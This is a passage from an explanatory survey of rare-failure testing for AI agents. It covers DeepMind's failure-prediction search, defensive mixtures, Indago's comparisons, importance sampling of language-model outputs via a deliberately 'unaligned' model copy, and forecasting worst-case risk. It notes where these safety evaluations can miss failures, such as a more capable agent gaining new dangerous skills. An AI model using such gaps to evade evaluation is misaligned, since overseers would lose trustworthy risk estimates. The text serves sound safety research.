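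The last safeguard is to run random testing in parallel. If half the episodes are random, the tester will need at most about twice as many episodes as with random testing alone, however bad the predictor is. But this won't quickly reveal that the predictor is bad. If a tester ran 15,000 random episodes alongside the 15,000 guided ones, there would be an 87% chance that the median humanoid never fell in the random episodes. A low guided estimate would then look consistent with the random results.

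Hesterberg had proposed a neater version of the same idea, called a defensive mixture. The tester draws a fraction λ of the conditions from P_X and the rest from the guided proposal, then weights every result using the combined distribution. No failure can then have a weight above 1/λ, and the variance can't be much more than 1/λ times that of random testing. With λ = 1/2 this is the same factor of 2, but there is only one estimate, and any unexpected failure counts towards it. Hesterberg generally used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5. In the bell-curve example, λ = 0.1 would reveal one of the missed failures about every 7,400 tests. Owen points out that the mixture can be worse than the guided proposal alone if that proposal was already very good.

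Later methods use similar precautions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) mixes a learned proposal with the normal distribution, in proportions the tester chooses. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combines several proposals so that different ones can cover different kinds of failure.

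Arief and colleagues aim for an upper limit on the failure probability instead of an exact estimate. They train a classifier to identify a region that contains every failure, and then estimate the probability of landing in that region. If the classifier is poor, the region is too large and the estimate is too high, which is safer than an estimate that is too low. But their guarantee that the region contains every failure depends on the assumption, roughly, that if a condition causes a failure, pushing all its inputs further in the dangerous direction will cause one too. That may be reasonable for inputs such as the speed of an oncoming car, but the joint angles of a humanoid have no obvious dangerous direction.

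## How others received, tested and departed from the method

### DeepMind's wider programme

In a March 2019 DeepMind blog post on finding bugs in learned models, Kohli and colleagues presented the paper as part of a larger effort. They defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with what a system is meant to do, and described three ways to deal with bugs. Adversarial testing searches for situations in which the system fails. Robust training makes the system meet its requirements beyond its training examples. Formal verification proves that no input within a given range can cause a failure.

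Testing can't prove that a system is safe, because a tester who finds no failures may have searched badly. Testing therefore tends to make systems look more reliable than they are. Verification avoids this by covering a whole range of inputs at once, such as every slightly altered version of a photograph. It calculates a region that contains every output the network could produce from those inputs. If the region contains no wrong answers, the network can't fail on any of those inputs. But the region can be too large, and then the proof fails even though the network is safe. The methods also scale poorly to large networks, and the results in the post are for image classifiers. A proof that a humanoid never falls would have to cover the simulated physics as well as the network.

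Besides the failure predictor, the post describes a second kind of adversarial testing. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes, and asked whether agents with high average scores still fail badly in particular settings. The agents matched human performance on average, but the researchers found simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. These mazes stayed difficult even after the researchers removed many of the walls. Ruderman, Uesato, Kumar and Kohli worked on both this paper and *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*.

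The maze search changes a maze, runs the agent in it, and uses the agent's performance, rather than a predictor, to choose the next change. Biagiola and Tonella point out that this requires too much computation when episodes take longer to simulate. The search can also produce mazes that could never have appeared in training. A failure in such a maze reveals a weakness that may not matter in ordinary use. The search in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* avoids this problem because it considers only initial conditions from the normal distribution.

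In Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview, Kohli rejected the idea that safety work is a tax on AI development. He compared safety work to wearing a seatbelt, which will probably make no difference on a one-kilometre drive but makes a driver going around the world more likely to finish. Wiblin suggested that a bridge that falls down isn't really a bridge, and Kohli agreed that reliability is just as central to building AI.

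Kohli also compared adversarial testing to an exam that chooses each question based on the previous answers. He added that testers can learn something about how a car makes decisions even from a faultless drive, which can help them choose the next test. The method in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* is less adaptive, because its predictor stays the same throughout the search and the predictor's only training signal is whether each episode ended in failure.

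### An objection about more capable agents

The Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research on AI safety, highlighted the paper in late 2019. The reviewer, Nicholas, was "quite excited" about work on preventing unlikely catastrophes, particularly because it is relevant to existential risk. He found it plausible that, earlier in training, agents fail in related ways but more often, and said this matched most of his experience of training neural networks.

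His summary slightly overstated the method's savings. He wrote that it reduces the number of samples needed for an accurate risk estimate by "multiple orders of magnitude". The failure search achieved savings of that size, but risk estimation needed only 15 to 34 times fewer episodes.

Nicholas also objected that if an agent learns how to start a car, for example, situations in which it has access to one become much more dangerous. He wanted a theoretical analysis of when the continuation approach would work for more powerful agents.

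Uesato and colleagues had already acknowledged that a finished agent might fail in new ways, but the car example gives a reason to expect this from more capable agents in particular. A humanoid falls because it lacks a skill, which weaker humanoids lack even more. The agent with the car is dangerous because it has learned to start cars, and its earlier versions were harmless around them only because they couldn't.

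Learning to start a car changes g(x), the relative danger of different initial conditions. A predictor trained on the old log could rate situations with a car as safe. The search would then avoid them, so guided testing could be worse than random testing at finding this kind of failure.

### Indago: a direct comparison

Biagiola and Tonella tested the failure search against their own tool, Indago, which also trains a predictor on the agent's training log. Uesato and colleagues' search, which Biagiola and Tonella call "sampling", generates many random initial conditions and picks the one the predictor scores highest. Indago instead takes one condition and makes small changes to it, keeping those that raise the score.

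The most effective versions of Indago start from conditions that caused failures during training. The finished agent may have learned to handle those exact conditions but still fail in slightly harder ones. Indago therefore calculates how sensitive the predictor's score is to each part of a condition and changes the most influential part. In a parking task, for example, it might turn the car further away from its target space. One version uses hill climbing, which improves a single condition at a time, and another uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of conditions and combines the best ones.

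The researchers used three tasks: parking a car, making a simulated humanoid walk, and driving a small car around a track using camera images. Each method had to choose 100 initial conditions, with five seconds to find each one, or 30 seconds for driving. The humanoid and driving simulators are partly random, so the researchers ran the agent ten times from each condition and counted a failure only if more than half of the runs failed. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. The table shows the average number of failures per 100 conditions:

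| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The paper's main claim is that Indago finds 50% more failures than sampling. The 50% figure is for the hill-climbing version, which found about nine failures on average across the three tasks, while sampling found about six. Biagiola and Tonella preferred hill climbing to the genetic algorithm because it found more varied failures.

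The advantage depended on the task. Parking has few restrictions and many either-or settings, such as whether a space is occupied, so random sampling quickly produces good candidates. The humanoid's starting position has 47 continuous values, and dangerous combinations are harder to find by chance. Driving tracks must meet strict rules to be valid, so modifying an existing track is quicker than generating new ones.

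The researchers measured variety by grouping similar failures into clusters, then checking how many clusters each method reached and how evenly its failures were spread among them. Failures found by Indago's hill-climbing version were 78% more diverse in their initial conditions than those found by sampling, and 74% more diverse in how the agent behaved. In parking, both methods found 13 failures, but sampling reached only half of the clusters of initial conditions, while Indago reached all of them.

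The researchers also checked that the failures were avoidable. They continued training each agent on the conditions in which it had failed, and every agent learned to handle them.

### How far the comparison goes

The results support the idea of learning from a training log. Sampling found 13 times as many failures as random testing in parking and five times as many in driving. In the humanoid task, the average number of failures rounds to one for both methods, but Biagiola and Tonella still report a statistically significant difference.

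These gains are tiny compared with the 3,100-fold reduction for DeepMind's humanoid, but these agents were far less reliable. If random testing already finds a failure in one of every 100 conditions, no method can do more than 100 times better. The predictors also had much less data, with logs of between 7,000 and 11,300 episodes, compared with the 200,000 that Uesato and colleagues kept for the humanoid. The driving predictor detected only 12% of the failures in held-out data, and only a quarter of the conditions it flagged were real failures. The experiment therefore shows which search makes better use of a rough predictor when random testing can already find the agents' failures.

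Even replaying old failures worked well on these less reliable agents. It exposed 31 failures in parking, more than either version of Indago did, but had found none in DeepMind's driving agents.

Biagiola and Tonella then trained agents on easier versions of the tasks, so that replay would be less effective. Replay found 1 failure in parking, 1 in the humanoid task and 2 in driving. A version of Indago trained on graded scores found 3, 12 and 10 in the same tasks. This experiment was closer to the conditions DeepMind designed its method for, but it did not include sampling.

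They also tested only failure search, not risk estimation. It would be difficult to estimate a failure rate from Indago's results, because the importance sampling weights would be very hard to calculate after a long series of selected changes.

### Searching for different kinds of failure

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, made variety an explicit goal. Their tool, Indago-Nexus, looks for initial conditions that have a high predicted chance of failure and differ from those it has already selected. They compared it with the genetic-algorithm version of Indago on the same three tasks, running each tool 50 times. They clustered the agent's movements and counted each cluster as one kind of failure.

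In parking, the median run of Indago-Nexus found seven kinds of failure, compared with five for Indago, although it found fewer failures overall (10 instead of 14.5). In driving, it found 5.5 kinds instead of three, but the results varied widely between runs. For the humanoid, both tools found one kind. Indago-Nexus took between 18% and 67% less time than Indago to find its first failure, depending on the task.

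The choice of baseline probably favored the new tool. Bartlett and colleagues picked the version of Indago that finds the most failures, but Biagiola and Tonella had already shown that the failures it finds are less varied than those found by hill climbing. A comparison with hill climbing would have been a harder test of whether the new tool improves variety.

### Rare outputs from language models

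All of these methods look for dangerous starting situations. A language model can also fail on an ordinary prompt by chance. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt might produce a harmless answer a million times and then a harmful one.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens for a fixed prompt. It doesn't cite *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* and takes importance sampling from the older statistical literature, but its problem fits the same notation, with the prompt as the initial condition, x, and the random token choices as Z. Z was hidden in DeepMind's experiments, but a language model gives the probability of every token it might write, so a tester can apply importance sampling to Z itself.

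The proposal distribution is a copy of the model with slightly altered parameters, which produces the rare event much more often. An output's importance weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Each probability is the product of the output's token probabilities, so small differences compound. If the original model gives each of 50 tokens a probability 10% higher than the copy does, the output's importance weight is 1.1^50, or about 117.

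A good copy therefore has to produce the event often and preserve the relative probabilities of the different ways it can happen. If the copy produces the event in 10% of its outputs and preserves those relative probabilities perfectly, 1,000 outputs give an estimate with a typical error of just under 10%. For an event with a probability of one in 100 million, random sampling would need about 11 billion outputs to match that accuracy.

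The researchers train the copy with a score that rises as the event becomes more likely. If the event is a particular word appearing, the score is based on the probability the copy gives that word at each step. This works even if the word has never appeared in a sample, so the method needs no examples of the failure. A penalty stops the copy from moving too far from the original model, and it becomes stronger if the weights of the sampled outputs get too uneven.

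Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). The table gives some results for GPT-2 Small. It shows how many outputs were needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability, and how much less computation the method used, counting the training of the copy.

| Event | Probability | Random sampling | Altered copy | Saving in cost |
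|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen token within 50 (average of ten events) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three words in a set order within ten tokens | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three words in any order within ten tokens | 1 in 270,000 | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three more common words in a set order within ten tokens | 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 256 | None; costs over twice as much |

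The method is most useful for very rare events. For more common ones, training the copy takes more work than it saves. Events that can happen in several ways are also harder for the method to handle, as the results for three words in any order show.

The researchers chose these simple events because they could check the answers. At each step of an ordinary output, the model assigns a probability to the chosen token appearing next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging over many outputs, gives an accurate probability even if the token never appears. No similar shortcut exists for an event such as an agent deleting an important database, so it is unclear how accurate the method would be for realistic failures. The models were also small by current standards.

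This approach may also miss some of the ways an event can happen, because the training score may favour others. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from the weights of sampled outputs what the samples have missed.

### Avoiding failures during the test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) cite *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* as one of several works on simulating rare events. They accept that importance sampling can be accurate but object that it deliberately causes many failures during testing, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

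Failures during testing aren't a serious problem in DeepMind's experiments, since a simulated humanoid can fall thousands of times without hurting anyone. They matter more with a physical robot or an AI agent that has access to real computer systems. The same concern applies to Iterative Unalignment, which deliberately makes a copy of the model that fails more often. Anyone using it on an agent that can take harmful actions would need to isolate the copy very carefully.

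Schwarzer and Niekum build on a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025. The tester gives each test input a score for how close the model came to failing, and then extrapolates from the highest scores. The method assumes that near the top of the range,

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b,

where S(τ) is the share of inputs that score above τ. Each tenfold increase in rarity then raises the score by the same amount. If one input in 100 scores above 10 and one in 1,000 scores above 12, the forecast is that one in 10,000 will score above 14. The tester never has to observe a failure.

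But the forecast can be far too low if the test inputs omit a rare, dangerous type that appears in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all 11 language models they tested.

Their solution is to change the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a much larger set that stands in for real use. They use the smaller set to forecast the highest scores in the larger one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. Their main method uses only adjustments that lower an input's risk score, so that training is less likely to make the model predictable by making it more dangerous.

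One experiment used an agent that moves around a grid and must avoid traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so a test set of 96 layouts usually had none of these, while the larger set of 1,920 had about three. The researchers' method reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training to improve the agent's performance. When they also corrected each forecast using past errors, the reduction was 52-fold with their method and 26-fold with ordinary training. In another experiment, where a language model had to keep a password secret, their method reduced the squared error about 60-fold, while training the model directly to leak less reduced it less than sixfold.

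The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. The method also needs scores for a very large set of inputs during training. They therefore expect it to be most useful when a developer has to make many later forecasts from small test sets.
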